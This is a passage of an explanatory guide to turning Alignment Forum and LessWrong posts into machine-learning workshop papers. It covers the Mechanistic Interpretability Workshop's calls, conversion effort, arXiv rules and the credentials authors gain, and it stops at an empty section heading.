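# Turning Alignment Forum and LessWrong posts into machine-learning workshop papers

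## What are these workshops, and do they accept work already posted on a forum?

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what their developers and users intend. Much of the research first appears as posts on two linked websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where readers comment and vote but nobody formally reviews a post. Some authors later rewrite a post as a workshop paper, a short reviewed paper that they present at a one-day meeting attached to a large machine-learning conference. For many of them, the obvious choice is the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which covers research that uses a neural network's internal states to explain how the network works. The workshop has met three times, at ICML in Vienna in July 2024, at NeurIPS in December 2025, and at ICML in Seoul in July 2026.

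A forum post is very probably eligible there. In 2024 the organisers excluded only work that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had already accepted, and in 2026 they invited work "at any stage". Neither rule mentions blog posts, so this is an inference.

### The two forums

LessWrong is a general discussion site, founded in 2009, with many readers interested in AI. Anyone can open an account and submit a post, though moderators screen newcomers. The Alignment Forum is narrower, and only approved members post there directly. Their posts also appear on LessWrong. According to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*, the forum replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, a site from around 2015, and opened under its present name on 29 October 2018 after a beta that July.

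Readers vote on a post after it is published. The site shows the total as points, and an author's points add up to a public score called "karma". The response can be uneven even for an author with high karma. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who helped organise the workshops, had more than 13,000. His author page showed 133 points and 35 comments for "A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability" (December 2025), but 51 points and no comments for a 20-minute post from the previous month on whether language models notice tampering with their written reasoning. Points are some evidence that people found a post interesting but weak evidence that anybody checked it, and an author who wants criticism of an experiment may get none.

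Alignment research appeared on forums partly because its early community formed there. In the 2000s and early 2010s, a small group worked on the subject, many of them outside universities, and much of their work was conceptual argument that did not suit a machine-learning paper. Forums also had no deadlines, page limits or entry requirements. According to the EA Forum, the Alignment Forum's founders wanted an online hub where established researchers could discuss new ideas and newcomers could join them. Academic venues came later. *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*, which announced the first workshop to Alignment Forum readers, described the event as "a lagging indicator of mech interp gaining legitimacy as an academic field". The organisers recruited from the forums from the start, using the same post to ask readers with relevant projects to submit papers.

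### How a workshop differs from the conference and from arXiv

ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) are two of the largest annual machine-learning conferences. A main-conference paper is one that the conference itself accepts. ICML 2026 received 23,918 submissions, according to Heidelberg University's *ICML 2026* (2026). The journalist 陈 (2026), in *ICML 精选 Spotlight Poster 汇总*, reports that 6,352 were accepted, so the acceptance rate was about 27%. ICML formally publishes in the series Proceedings of Machine Learning Research (PMLR), where the accepted papers form a permanent, citable volume, *Proceedings of the 43rd International Conference on Machine Learning* (2026), dated 29 September.

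Workshops take place alongside the main conference, usually just after it. Groups of researchers propose them and the conference picks some. ICML received 247 proposals for 2026, up from about 150 the year before, and chose 44. Each chosen group then writes its own call for papers, a notice of what authors may submit, in what format and by when. NeurIPS describes its workshops as an "informal, dynamic venue for in-person discussion of work in progress". ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, encourages every workshop to run a track for tiny or short papers, partly to reach authors who don't usually take part in such conferences. Its examples of suitable work, which many forum posts already roughly match, include a test of a simple unpublished idea, a modest but self-contained theoretical result, and a re-analysis of somebody else's paper.

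Most machine-learning workshops are non-archival, meaning that other venues don't count an accepted paper as formally published, so its author can submit it to them later. The workshop may still display the paper publicly, often on OpenReview, the website most of these workshops use for submissions.

The arXiv server hosts preprints, which are papers that authors make public without peer review, though moderators check that each submission is a scholarly paper in a suitable subject area. An author can post the same work on a forum and on arXiv and present it at a non-archival workshop, but only the workshop will supply reviewers.

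### The 2024 call

The organisers of the ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop asked for short papers of up to 4 pages or long papers of up to 8, by 29 May 2024. References and appendices had no page limit, but reviewers did not have to read them. Review was double-blind, so authors and reviewers did not know each other's identities. Reviewers were to judge originality, technical strength and relevance to the workshop's topics. The three best papers won $1,000, $500 and $250, and the top prize went to a paper on the geometry of concepts inside large language models.

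Those criteria suggest a conventional research paper, but the organisers defined acceptable work much more widely. After a list of topics that ran from new techniques to basic science, they added anything that authors could convincingly argue moves the field forward. They also said they would take:

- rigorous negative results
- open-source software, models and datasets
- coding tutorials
- distillations, meaning clear explanations of important ideas that the existing literature explains badly
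- position pieces, for example on what researchers should mean by a "feature" of a network

Negative results, distillations and position pieces are common on the forums but harder to get into a main conference, where reviewers tend to look for a new method or a positive finding. Papers based on such posts had a better chance here than the "novelty" criterion would suggest, provided they explained how they were useful to the field.

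Authors could submit work that was under review elsewhere at the time, or that had been or would be presented at another non-archival venue, such as a different workshop. They could not submit work that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had published or accepted. The call has no clause on blog posts, forum posts or preprints.

A forum is not a peer-reviewed conference or journal, so the exclusion does not cover forum posts. The call also allows papers from other workshops, and it would be odd to accept a paper that had already been reviewed and presented but refuse one that had only appeared on a website. The call's reading list also suggests that forum posts are acceptable. It includes causal scrubbing, a way of testing an explanation of a network by swapping out the internal activity that should not matter if the explanation is right. Lawrence Chan, one of the workshop's organisers,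 and colleagues published that method as a series of Alignment Forum posts in 2022. Since the organisers cite forum posts as part of the literature, they seem unlikely to reject a paper because it was first posted on a forum.

Even on this reading, it is uncertain how reviewers will treat originality and anonymity. A reviewer who remembers the post could think the paper's idea is old, and the call gives reviewers no instruction about an author's own earlier post. Searching for the title may also reveal the author's name. Under ICML's 2025 rules for main-conference papers, a report already online that identifies the authors does not breach double-blind review, and reviewers should not search for one. A workshop need not adopt this rule, but it is a reasonable guide to what machine-learning reviewers expect.

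In the call, the organisers also told people without a university or company email address to register on OpenReview by 14 May, 15 days before the deadline, because their accounts could take up to two weeks to be approved. Independent researchers, who write a good share of forum posts, are the most likely to be affected by this delay.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) emailed its second call to subscribers on 13 July 2025, keeping the limit for short papers at 4 pages and raising the limit for long papers to 9. In both years the long limit matched the host conference's, so an author could submit a main-conference manuscript with little cutting. The single test for acceptance was now whether a paper argued convincingly that it furthers the field, which the organisers defined as improving people's ability to understand neural networks through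 their internal states. On 5 August the organisers opened submissions with a second email, in which they promised "an expansive view" of what furthering the field can mean and welcomed papers under review at NeurIPS.

Neither email mentions a rule about earlier blog posts or papers already accepted elsewhere. Both are short notices that refer readers to the workshop's website for more, so the organisers may have rules that they left out.

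The organisers of the third workshop, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, put their rule on earlier work in the announcement itself, an email of 8 April titled *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026). The workshop is non-archival, so they welcomed work at any stage, naming papers already accepted to the ICML main conference, papers under review at NeurIPS, and unpublished work. They again did not mention blog posts, but it is hard to see how "any stage" could exclude a forum post, whether or not it counts as "published". The email gives no page limit and refers authors to the full call for scope and formatting, where they can also check for any condition on earlier posts before starting to write. Authors had only 40 days between the emailed call and the deadline in 2025, and 30 in 2026.

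Papers accepted at ICML were barred in 2024 but welcome in 2026. A converted forum post therefore competed in 2024 mainly with work that was unfinished or had not been accepted elsewhere. In 2026 it also competed with papers that had passed main-conference review, some from large teams that had spent months on experiments. It is unclear how many such papers were submitted or how they affected anyone's chances of acceptance.

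### How large the workshops have become

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. The ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop lists 93 accepted papers for 2024, an acceptance rate of 65%. That is well over twice the rate at the ICML main conference in 2026. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the third meeting, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, gives an audience of over 600 for the workshop at NeurIPS 2025.

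The 65% figure is a poor guide to later years. By 2026 the conference venue had room for only about 200 of the workshop's posters, one for every four submissions. The organisers did not want to reject good papers for lack of space, so they created a second tier of acceptance, the virtual poster. They also rejected 59 submissions before review because the abstract was incomprehensible or the bibliography contained flagrant fabrications.

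This arrangement probably softens the competition from main-conference papers. If space does not limit the number of acceptances, a workshop can accept a strong ICML paper without rejecting a converted post. The ICML paper could still take the post's place in the poster hall, which matters to an author who wants to talk with other researchers.

### Other workshops and the next opportunity

The rules vary enough between venues, and even within one workshop, that an author has to read each call for papers. BlackboxNLP, a long-running workshop on interpreting language models, offered two tracks for its 2026 meeting. Papers in the archival track must be unpublished and cannot appear elsewhere, while the non-archival track takes two-page abstracts. An author who wants to keep the option of a later main-conference paper is better off submitting an abstract.

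ICLR has also run a main-conference track for blog posts. It suits few alignment authors, because a post must not advertise past publications by its own authors or their laboratory, and reviewers check that it treats the papers it discusses critically and objectively. A forum post that explains or criticises other people's work might fit.

None of the 102 workshops that NeurIPS (2026) accepted, from 477 proposals, is called the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop. The accepted workshops will meet in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta between 11 and 13 December 2026, and the closest in subject are "Interpretability as a Science" in Sydney and "Interpretability for Discovery" in Atlanta. The conference suggested 29 August as the deadline for papers, so an author who starts converting a post now is almost certainly writing for a 2027 workshop, whose call may differ from those of all three workshops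 named here.

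## How is a post turned into a workshop paper, and how long does it take?

Authors aiming for a 2027 workshop can do most of the conversion before the call for papers appears, since only the page limit, the template and a few rules depend on it. Most of the effort goes into deciding what the paper claims, running the experiments the post skipped, and rewriting. This has taken authors roughly 100 to 150 hours for full-length preprints. A four-page workshop paper probably takes less, but none of the recorded figures are for a paper that short.

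### Choosing the claims

A paper has to be much narrower than a forum post, which can cover everything that happened in a project, including side results and unexplained surprises. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda recommends cutting a project down to one, two or three specific claims with a common theme, because readers rarely remember more than a few sentences. One claim is enough if the evidence for it is strong. Nanda has supervised more than 20 papers, mostly in mechanistic interpretability, so his advice suits these workshops well, but he aims it more at finding the truth than at getting papers accepted.

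Broader claims need more evidence. One trustworthy example can show that something happens at least once, but showing that it happens generally takes many models or settings. An author with a small experiment can therefore narrow the claim instead of running more experiments. Nanda also suggests showing the findings to somebody and asking which interests them most. The comments on a forum post may already show this.

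The author then has to find out which claims are new. This can be hard for someone who knows the forums better than the academic literature, since an idea that was new on LessWrong may already have appeared in a journal under another name. Nanda suggests a quick search with a language model, though he thinks reading the papers is much better. The paper should state which claims are new and which are not.

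Nanda's own work on refusal shows how fine the distinction between new and known results can be. He and his co-authors found that a single direction in a language model's internal activity controls whether it refuses a request. Researchers already knew that models represent many concepts as directions, and some had looked for a refusal direction, with weaker results. Nanda and his co-authors therefore had to explain that their paper was new in its choice of concept, its much larger effects and its wider range of models. If an author finds the post's main claim in earlier work, the post may still be a useful replication. Nanda values replications, but he warns that many reviewers do not.

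### Adding the evidence that reviewers expect

Posts probably most often lack a baseline, meaning a comparison with the method people would otherwise use. Nanda complains that interpretability researchers often show that a technique gives decent results without showing that it beats the alternatives. He wants authors to tune the rival method as carefully as their own. If a new method makes several changes at once, the author should also remove them one at a time to see which ones matter.

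Forum posts often illustrate a finding with the author's favourite examples, which will leave a sceptical reviewer wondering about the rest. The paper should therefore include randomly chosen examples too, along with sample sizes and some measure of how much the results vary between runs. For exploratory work, Nanda distrusts any result with a p-value above 0.001. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect.) He cites 103 attempts to replicate psychology findings, in which 74% of the findings with p-values up to 0.005 replicated, compared with 28% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. The usual 0.05 threshold therefore looks too generous, although psychology is a different field.

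Before writing, the author should also check that the original results are right. Nanda recommends verifying at least three-quarters of the experiments in the paper and re-implementing the critical ones in a different way where possible. For a post about software, the equivalent step is to compare the new tool with existing ones and give some examples of research it makes easier.

### Writing it up

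Nanda recommends writing the claims as bullet points, outlining the introduction, outlining the whole paper, drafting the figures, and only then writing prose, with feedback at each stage. The abstract starts with an uncontroversial sentence that places the paper in its subfield, followed by the problem, the main contribution, the evidence (preferably with a number) and why it matters. The introduction makes the same points in more detail, with citations, and ends with a list of contributions. He suggests, half joking, that authors spend equal time on each of the abstract, the introduction, the figures and everything else, because far more people read the first few parts.

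Most forum posts have no related-work section. Nanda finds these sections tedious and puts his near the end, but he still expects a paper to explain how it differs from the closest earlier work.

Derivations, settings and further examples that don't fit in the main text can go into appendices. The evidence for the main claim has to stay in the main text, because reviewers aren't required to read appendices. Papers also tend to leave out practical knowledge, such as which approaches failed and what the author suspects but cannot prove. Nanda likes to put this in an appendix or an accompanying blog post. An author converting a forum post already has the blog post, so they can cut this material from the paper without losing it.

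Some of the language also needs translating. Forum authors write that a result made them "update", meaning it changed how likely they thought something was, and they often assume readers know the site's earlier debates, which workshop reviewers may not. Nanda would leave "language model" undefined but define a sparse autoencoder, a standard interpretability tool, even for machine-learning readers.

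### Formatting, anonymity and submission

The 2024 workshop required ICML's template for LaTeX, the typesetting system most machine-learning researchers use to write papers. For its 2026 main conference, ICML supports no other software and automatically rejects papers that ignore the format or reveal their authors. Authors can pay someone else to do the typesetting, as Nanda once did, spending about $200 to have a long post converted to LaTeX.

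To anonymise the paper, the author removes names, affiliations and any acknowledgements that would identify them. The author also checks for phrases such as "our previous post" and for links to code, because a repository's address often contains its owner's name. OpenReview records the authors' identities but hides them from the reviewers.

The original post can stay online under the author's name, because double-blind review requires only the submission to be anonymous and ICML's main-conference rule allows a public version elsewhere. Some reviewers will still recognise a popular post, but the author can make accidental discovery less likely by giving the paper a new title and not promoting the post during review. It is less clear whether the paper should cite the post. Citing it in the third person credits the earlier version without revealing authorship, but a reviewer may then ask what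 the paper adds, so it is safest to ask the organisers. Authors who send BlackboxNLP a two-page abstract avoid the problem, because that track is not double-blind.

Submission is quick once the author has an OpenReview account, but independent researchers should allow two weeks to get one. In 2024 the ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop announced decisions on 23 June, 25 days after the deadline, and gave authors until 14 July to send a final version. In 2026 the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop took five weeks to decide, from 8 May to 12 June.

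### A post and its paper compared

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) presented a way of interpreting part of a language model in an Alignment Forum post, *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models*, on 30 April 2024. The paper, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), appeared as a preprint seven weeks later, on 17 June. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists it at an ICML 2024 workshop and at the NeurIPS 2024 main conference. The preprint may differ from the version that the workshop's reviewers read.

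The work concerns the model's MLP layers, whose individual neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things. A transcoder is a wider substitute for one of these layers, trained to produce the same output while keeping few of its units active at once. Each unit, or "feature", tends to respond to something recognisable, such as Polish surnames. A sparse autoencoder finds similar features in the model's activity at a single point, but it doesn't show how an MLP layer computes them.

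| | Forum post, 30 April | Preprint, 17 June |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT2-small | GPT2-small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B |
| Human check of features | 30 transcoder features | 50 transcoder and 50 autoencoder features, shuffled, with their origin hidden |
| Attempts to work out a feature without seeing the text that activates it | One described, others supplied as code | Nine, with one described in the main text |
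| Test on behaviour that other researchers had already explained | None | How GPT2-small picks a later year |
| Earlier work | Brief credits | A full section |

Both versions claim that transcoders are about as good as sparse autoencoders and that they allow a kind of analysis autoencoders do not. The paper mostly adds evidence. The human check in the post had no comparison group. For the paper, Dunefsky and colleagues judged both kinds of feature without knowing which was which, and rated 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 autoencoder features. The gap is small for samples of that size, and they claim only that the two are roughly equal.

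The test on years compares the transcoder with a baseline, the model's ordinary neurons. The post has no similar experiment, and a reviewer could reasonably have asked for one. Given the words "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT2-small has to continue with a number above 37, and earlier researchers had studied the neurons that do this. Dunefsky and colleagues switched off all but the most important transcoder features in one layer, did the same with the layer's neurons, and compared how well the model still performed. With fewer than 24 units left on, the transcoder did better. Its performance dropped sharply at the 24th, which they traced to one feature that raised the probability of every year equally. They plotted the results with and without that feature.

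They reused much of the rest. The main worked example, a feature that responds to semicolons in academic citations, kept the same input and almost the same steps. In the main text, they replaced the word "pullback", the post's name for the fixed strength of the connection between two features, with a plain description of the calculation, which multiplies one feature's output vector by another's input vector. They also cut an analogy with debugging software, a passage on detecting deception in a future AI system, and their surprise at how well transcoders did from the main text, and added a warning there that limited computing power had prevented a fuller search for the best autoencoder settings.

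One of the cuts made the paper less candid. Alongside the post, the authors released a case study in which they guessed a feature's meaning wrongly and pointed out the mistake. The paper's main text describes a success, refers readers to an appendix for the other cases, and never gives the number of correct guesses. A reviewer who read only the main text would have had too favorable a view of the results.

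Nobody recorded the hours. Seven weeks is a poor guide for other authors because the two lead authors had grants and an experienced supervisor. They had also said in the post that they planned further evaluations, so they would probably have done some of the new experiments anyway.

### Recorded hours

The best figures come from two conceptual papers that David Manheim helped convert into arXiv preprints. The first is based on Scott Garrabrant's post on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. Manheim estimated that the conversion took about 100 hours, shared among him, Garrabrant and several helpers. That time included writing new material on points where Manheim disagreed with the post, as well as LaTeX, diagrams and polishing.

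The second paper began as Issa Rice's post on why people work on agent foundations, the theory of how an ideal AI agent should reason and decide. Rice guessed that he had written the post in under 20 hours, not counting most of the reading and thinking, which he had done for a larger project. He then logged 89 hours converting it into a paper. Manheim spent another 20 to 60 hours and was surprised by the total of 109 to 149 hours. The conversion took about three to four full-time weeks for one person, at least five times as long as writing the post.

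Manheim thought much of this time improved the paper, because it went into further writing, figures and citations. He saw little value in adopting a more scholarly style or struggling with page margins and LaTeX code for diagrams. Neither author recorded how many hours went to each kind of work. For another project, Manheim's team paid an editor a couple of thousand dollars for probably a few dozen hours of work on a summary report. They skipped LaTeX and used screenshots for the diagrams, a shortcut that a workshop with a compulsory template doesn't allow.

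A four-page paper should take less time than either preprint, because it has room for perhaps one claim and a couple of figures and needs fewer citations. If the post's experiments are already sound, a few dozen hours seems plausible, but that is a guess. Neither preprint needed new experiments, but an interpretability post without a baseline may need weeks of them, even for a short paper. Nanda advises authors to switch from research to writing a month before the deadline. In 2026 the emailed call arrived a month before the deadline, so on that schedule anyone who waited for it had no time left for experiments.

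### AI writing tools

Both conversions predate the AI agents of 2026, which can search the literature, write code, run a missing baseline and move a post into LaTeX. Fixing margins and diagrams, which annoyed Manheim, should now take authors much less time. They still have to choose the claims and check the results, and they also have to check the agent's work. Invented references are a particular danger, since the 2026 organisers rejected papers for them before review.

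Writing the whole paper with AI is riskier. The organisers of the 2026 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop ran every submission through Pangram, which estimates how much of a text AI wrote. More than 90% of the papers they chose to spotlight had less than a quarter of their text flagged, and heavily flagged papers were accepted much less often. Pangram measures only style, so this doesn't prove that AI prose caused any rejections, and careless authors may use more of it. As a compromise, Nanda suggests that an author who is stuck ask a language model for a draft based on the outline and take any good ideas from it without copying the text.

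Some workshops forbid AI-written papers. ICLR required submissions to the tiny and short paper tracks of its 2026 workshops to be "primarily human-authored", but permitted AI assistance. It let organisers propose other workshops with AI systems as the main authors. In *Instructions*, the organisers of a NeurIPS 2026 workshop with a four-page limit also refuse AI-written submissions but allow AI help with editing and code. NeurIPS let authors use any tool for its 2025 main conference, but expected them to describe a language model's role if it was an important part of their method.

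An author with a long series of posts could now turn each one into a paper with fairly little effort. ICML has tightened its main-conference rules against such "thinly sliced contributions". An author who submitted several related papers to the 2026 conference had to cite and discuss each one in the others and give reviewers anonymised copies. A workshop may not have this rule, but one paper that combines the strongest results from the series will usually be easier to defend.

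## What does the author gain in citations, review and credentials?

For an author without an established reputation, the main gain is probably the credential. A paper is also easier to find and cite than a post, though nobody knows how many extra citations this brings. Much of that ease comes from being on arXiv, which has been harder to get into since October 2025. Workshop review more or less guarantees that somebody reads the paper, but acceptance is only weak evidence that the work is good.

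### Citations

Google Scholar, which many academics use to find papers, indexes documents that look like scholarly articles and shows how many times each has been cited. It covers arXiv and usually finds papers on OpenReview too. A forum post rarely gets a full entry, so a researcher who searches only Google Scholar will probably miss it.

Some readers search only Google Scholar and publication repositories. In a LessWrong discussion about putting posts on arXiv, a former research consultant who had summarised evidence for government and industry recalled leaving out almost everything those sources didn't index. Another participant saw little point in arXiv except status, because a search on an AI safety topic already puts forum posts at the top. Both could be right, since people who follow alignment research can find a post easily and a paper mainly helps the author reach everyone else.

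arXiv also reaches people who aren't searching for anything in particular, since newsletters and recommendation sites pick up new papers from it. Jan Brauner, the researcher who started the discussion in August 2022, expected the effect to compound: a paper that already has citations attracts more readers, and some of them cite it.

Brauner also thought that people writing for machine-learning conferences look more credible citing an arXiv paper than a forum post. With less confidence, he worried that somebody could extend an idea from a post and then claim all of it because posts "don't count". In interpretability, at least, authors do cite posts they find useful enough. Many papers cite a 2020 LessWrong post by the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist, which introduced the "logit lens", a way to read off what a language model would predict if it stopped partway through its layers.

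The most useful citation counts come from Manheim, who reported them for three preprints that began on the forums. The Goodhart paper had 7 citations in its first year and about 50 more by the time of his comment, at least four years after it appeared. The other two had gone online the year before his comment, and Google Scholar did not yet list any citations of either.

Even the Goodhart figures don't show what the conversion achieved. The paper added new material to Garrabrant's original ideas, and some of its readers might have cited the post if no paper had existed. A larger comparison would have a similar problem, because authors tend to convert their best posts. No study seems to have separated the effect of format from that of quality. A paper probably removes an obstacle to citation, but two of Manheim's three preprints show that this may not be enough.

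### The grokking post and arXiv's moderators

A workshop paper doesn't automatically become a preprint. The author has to submit it to arXiv separately, and the moderators there can refuse it.

ArXiv's moderators refused Nanda twice. In 2022 he and Tom Lieberum published a forum post on grokking, in which a neural network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. The two had worked out how a small network did modular addition, the arithmetic people use to add hours on a clock. Nanda printed the post to a PDF and uploaded it, and the moderators rejected it as a "Blog post", a content type arXiv does not accept.

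Several researchers blamed the formatting, including Dan Hendrycks, who had put many machine-learning papers on arXiv and had heard that Thomas Dietterich, a moderator, liked the content. Nanda then submitted the LaTeX version he had paid for. The moderators rejected that too, without giving a reason, and he gave up for the time being. He and several co-authors later rewrote the work as a conventional paper, which ICLR accepted for its 2023 main conference and which is now on arXiv. Typesetting was evidently not enough for this post, though we cannot tell which of the later changes made the difference.

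Other authors had mixed results with arXiv. Steven Byrnes made a PDF from a long series of posts on brain-like AI, and arXiv rejected it, again without an explanation. He suspected the single-column layout, the casual tone or the unusual mix of subjects. Another author had no trouble with a Word document made to look like LaTeX. Manheim never had a submission refused, even when he had no affiliation and even with one paper he later called poorly researched.

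Hendrycks suggested as a rule of thumb that work that took less than 300 hours probably shouldn't go on arXiv, which looks too strict. Manheim thought Garrabrant's post had taken far less than that, not counting earlier thinking and discussion, and the paper based on it did well. But Hendrycks was right that moderators judge substance as well as style. He warned that they would probably reject work at the level of a Stanford undergraduate team project.

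### arXiv's rules since October 2025

All of those submissions predate the restrictions arXiv introduced to cope with AI-written papers. Volunteers have to check submissions, and *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that the monthly number rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026.

The change that matters most to forum authors came in October 2025, when arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* that it would consider computer science review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Workshop review generally doesn't count. 404 Media reports that arXiv said it was enforcing an old rule, since it had never officially accepted such papers but had let some through when they were interesting and came from researchers it knew.

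If a post reports an experiment, its author can still submit it to arXiv as an ordinary research article. The same should be true of a post that proves a new theorem. But a post that argues for a research agenda is a position paper, and one that explains other people's work may well count as a review. The 2024 workshop welcomed both kinds, so an author could now get such a paper into a workshop and still be unable to put it on arXiv.

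The rule might also have kept out some of the earlier conversions. Rice and Manheim put their paper on agent foundations in Computers and Society, one of arXiv's computer science sections. The paper sets out other people's reasons for working on the subject, so a moderator today could easily call it a review. Researchers with similar papers can try a journal or a main conference that takes position papers, or settle for a repository with looser rules, such as OSF, where Byrnes put his rejected series.

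Anyone posting to a section of arXiv for the first time also needs an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Until January 2026, an email address from a recognised university or research institution was usually enough. Independent researchers generally needed an endorsement already, so the change mostly affects students and academics who are new to arXiv.

An endorser must have several fairly recent papers in the area. They have to check that the new paper suits the subject and that its author knows the basics, but not that the paper is correct. arXiv recommends asking somebody the author knows. Otherwise, the author can look up a closely related paper on arXiv, where a link shows which of its authors can endorse. It is often simpler for a co-author who has already posted in the section to submit the paper.

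Since May 2026, authors have faced a one-year ban from arXiv if moderators find "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a language model's output, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will take them. Dietterich's examples of such evidence are invented references and leftover remarks from the model, such as an offer to revise a summary. CERN Courier (2026) quotes a similar threshold from arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, so an ordinary mistake in a reference probably wouldn't lead to a ban.

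arXiv may struggle to enforce this. One study found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted on four preprint servers in 2025, and staff would have to judge each case and hear the appeals. Still, a ban would affect an author's future papers too, and arXiv holds each author responsible for the whole text, whoever or whatever wrote it.

In October 2026 arXiv also limited each submitter to two new papers a month and three active submissions at once. Rejected papers count towards the total, according to Avasthi (2026), who opposes the limit. The limit hardly affects somebody converting one post, but it would slow down anyone splitting a long series into separate papers. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv has also complained about "thin papers of narrow scope".

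The limit didn't immediately reduce submissions. arXiv received a record 42,152 that October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Dietterich says good papers can wait days or weeks because of the load on moderators, so anyone who wants a preprint online for a job application should submit it well ahead.

The shortest workshop papers carry some additional risk of being refused by arXiv. *Policies for specific content types* lists "very short work" among the things arXiv typically refuses, along with opinion pieces, course projects and undergraduate research, but doesn't define "very short". Since arXiv doesn't impose the workshop's page limit, the author can submit a longer version there and put back experiments that didn't fit into four pages.

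### What workshop review is worth

Workshop organisers assign reviewers to identify a paper's flaws, which no forum guarantees. Under double-blind review, reviewers are also less likely to be swayed by the author's reputation, which forum readers can see next to the post. Some alignment researchers still think forum comments are better, but an author who gets few comments has little to lose by trying review.

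Authors may also seek less criticism than is good for them. In a forum discussion about whether alignment needed its own journal, one researcher argued that feedback from people with a different outlook is uncomfortable to receive and takes effort to use. Authors can push themselves to get such feedback by submitting to a workshop.

The same researcher suggested several reasons why colleagues avoided peer review. It was slow, and even four months counted as fast. Few reviewers knew much about alignment, and many reviews were low-effort. Many alignment researchers had also never learned to write a paper that machine-learning conferences would accept.

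A specialist workshop decides on papers in about a month, and its reviewers are much more likely to know the subject than those at a general conference. Careless reviews may be at least as common as elsewhere. In 2026, 742 papers remained after the early rejections, so even two reviews of each would have meant almost 1,500 reviews in five weeks.

An author learns more from the reviewers' comments than from the decision. Nanda considers the bar for a workshop paper "much lower" than for a main-conference paper, and the 2024 workshop accepted almost two-thirds of its submissions. Acceptance therefore suggests little more than that the paper is competent and on topic.

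Review is unreliable even at the main conferences. In 2021 NeurIPS had two committees judge the same 882 submissions independently. They disagreed on 23%, and each committee rejected about half of the papers the other chose as spotlights, a distinction for especially good work. Workshop decisions are probably at least as inconsistent, since the papers are shorter and the reviewers have less time, but no workshop seems to have run the same test.

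A rejection is therefore a poor reason to abandon a paper. If the reviewers found a real error, the author should fix it, but if they only found the work unexciting, another workshop may well take it. A spotlight or a prize is harder to get than an ordinary acceptance and will impress people more, though the NeurIPS result suggests that luck plays a large part in those too.

### Credentials

There don't seem to be any figures on how often a workshop paper helps somebody get a job, a fellowship or a PhD place. The evidence is mostly opinion, and Nanda's is the most detailed. He has first-hand experience from supervising newcomers in MATS, a programme where they typically spend several months writing a paper with an experienced researcher's guidance. But he is only one person, and he thinks his field cares less about peer review than most academic subfields do.

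Nanda thinks public research is the best credential for anyone who wants a job, a PhD or a mentor in interpretability, because it proves they can carry out a project. In his view, employers look for evidence that is hard to fake, because they have to take a risk with very little information and every applicant is trying to look good. References don't help much unless the employer knows and trusts the person who wrote them. If the research is good enough, he says, people won't care whether the author did it on a prestigious PhD programme or alone.

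Taken literally, this is an argument for doing good research and making it public, which a forum post already does. Nanda still prefers papers. He finds an arXiv paper "much more legible than a blog post", and he thinks newcomers overestimate how good their work must be for arXiv or a workshop. He also says that a paper takes little extra effort if the post is already good. That is hard to reconcile with the 89 hours Rice logged, or with Nanda's own difficulties over the grokking post.

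How much a workshop paper helps probably depends on who is assessing the author. An interpretability researcher can read a post and judge it directly, so the paper may add little. A professor in another part of machine learning may never have heard of the Alignment Forum but will know what an ICML workshop is. For most PhD applications, the paper probably counts for more than the post, although this is a guess about how admissions committees behave. One participant in the arXiv discussion also wanted to share work without implying membership of "a somewhat weird group", and a paper makes that easier.

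A preprint alone might provide much of the same benefit. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Times Higher Education that in fields such as AI a complete paper on arXiv "can itself be a status-conferring accomplishment". But a workshop acceptance shows that reviewers thought the work worth presenting, and an author who presents a poster in person can also meet possible mentors and employers.

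A workshop paper may already be a weaker signal than it was when Nanda gave this advice in September 2025. AI agents can now do much of the work of producing a plausible short paper, and submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop have more than doubled since then. Employers and supervisors will probably rely less on seeing a paper listed on a CV and more on asking applicants to explain what they did. Applicants also face strong competition. Nanda says that people he supervises, many of them new to interpretability, can often publish at a top conference within a few months.

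Even a good paper won't be enough to get its author hired at most industry laboratories. Nanda warns that they expect much stronger engineering skills than academic groups do, because their researchers work in large codebases that hundreds of people share, and a small independent project gives little practice at that.

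## When is the effort wasted?

Turning a post into a paper is most clearly a waste when it takes weeks away from better research, or when the people who could use the work have already read the post. Alignment researchers disagree about how often that happens, and debated it in 2023 in the comments on a LessWrong post by David Krueger, a machine-learning academic who works on AI safety. Both sides relied on experience rather than data. They mostly had main-conference papers in mind, so several of the objections to conversion are much weaker for a four-page workshop paper.

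Krueger said he had urged safety researchers outside universities and the large AI companies to write up their work properly and submit it to machine-learning venues. They told him that it was a lot of work, that they already knew everyone they wanted to talk to, and that they didn't know how to write such papers. Krueger answered that people they had never met might have useful expertise, and that they could learn to write papers or hire someone to help. Since nobody seemed motivated, he concluded that funders should make grants conditional on "legible outputs", meaning work that outsiders can read and judge.

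Byrnes, who wrote the long series on brain-like AI, was the main critic. Manheim, who had helped turn two posts into preprints, mostly agreed with Krueger.

### Lost research time

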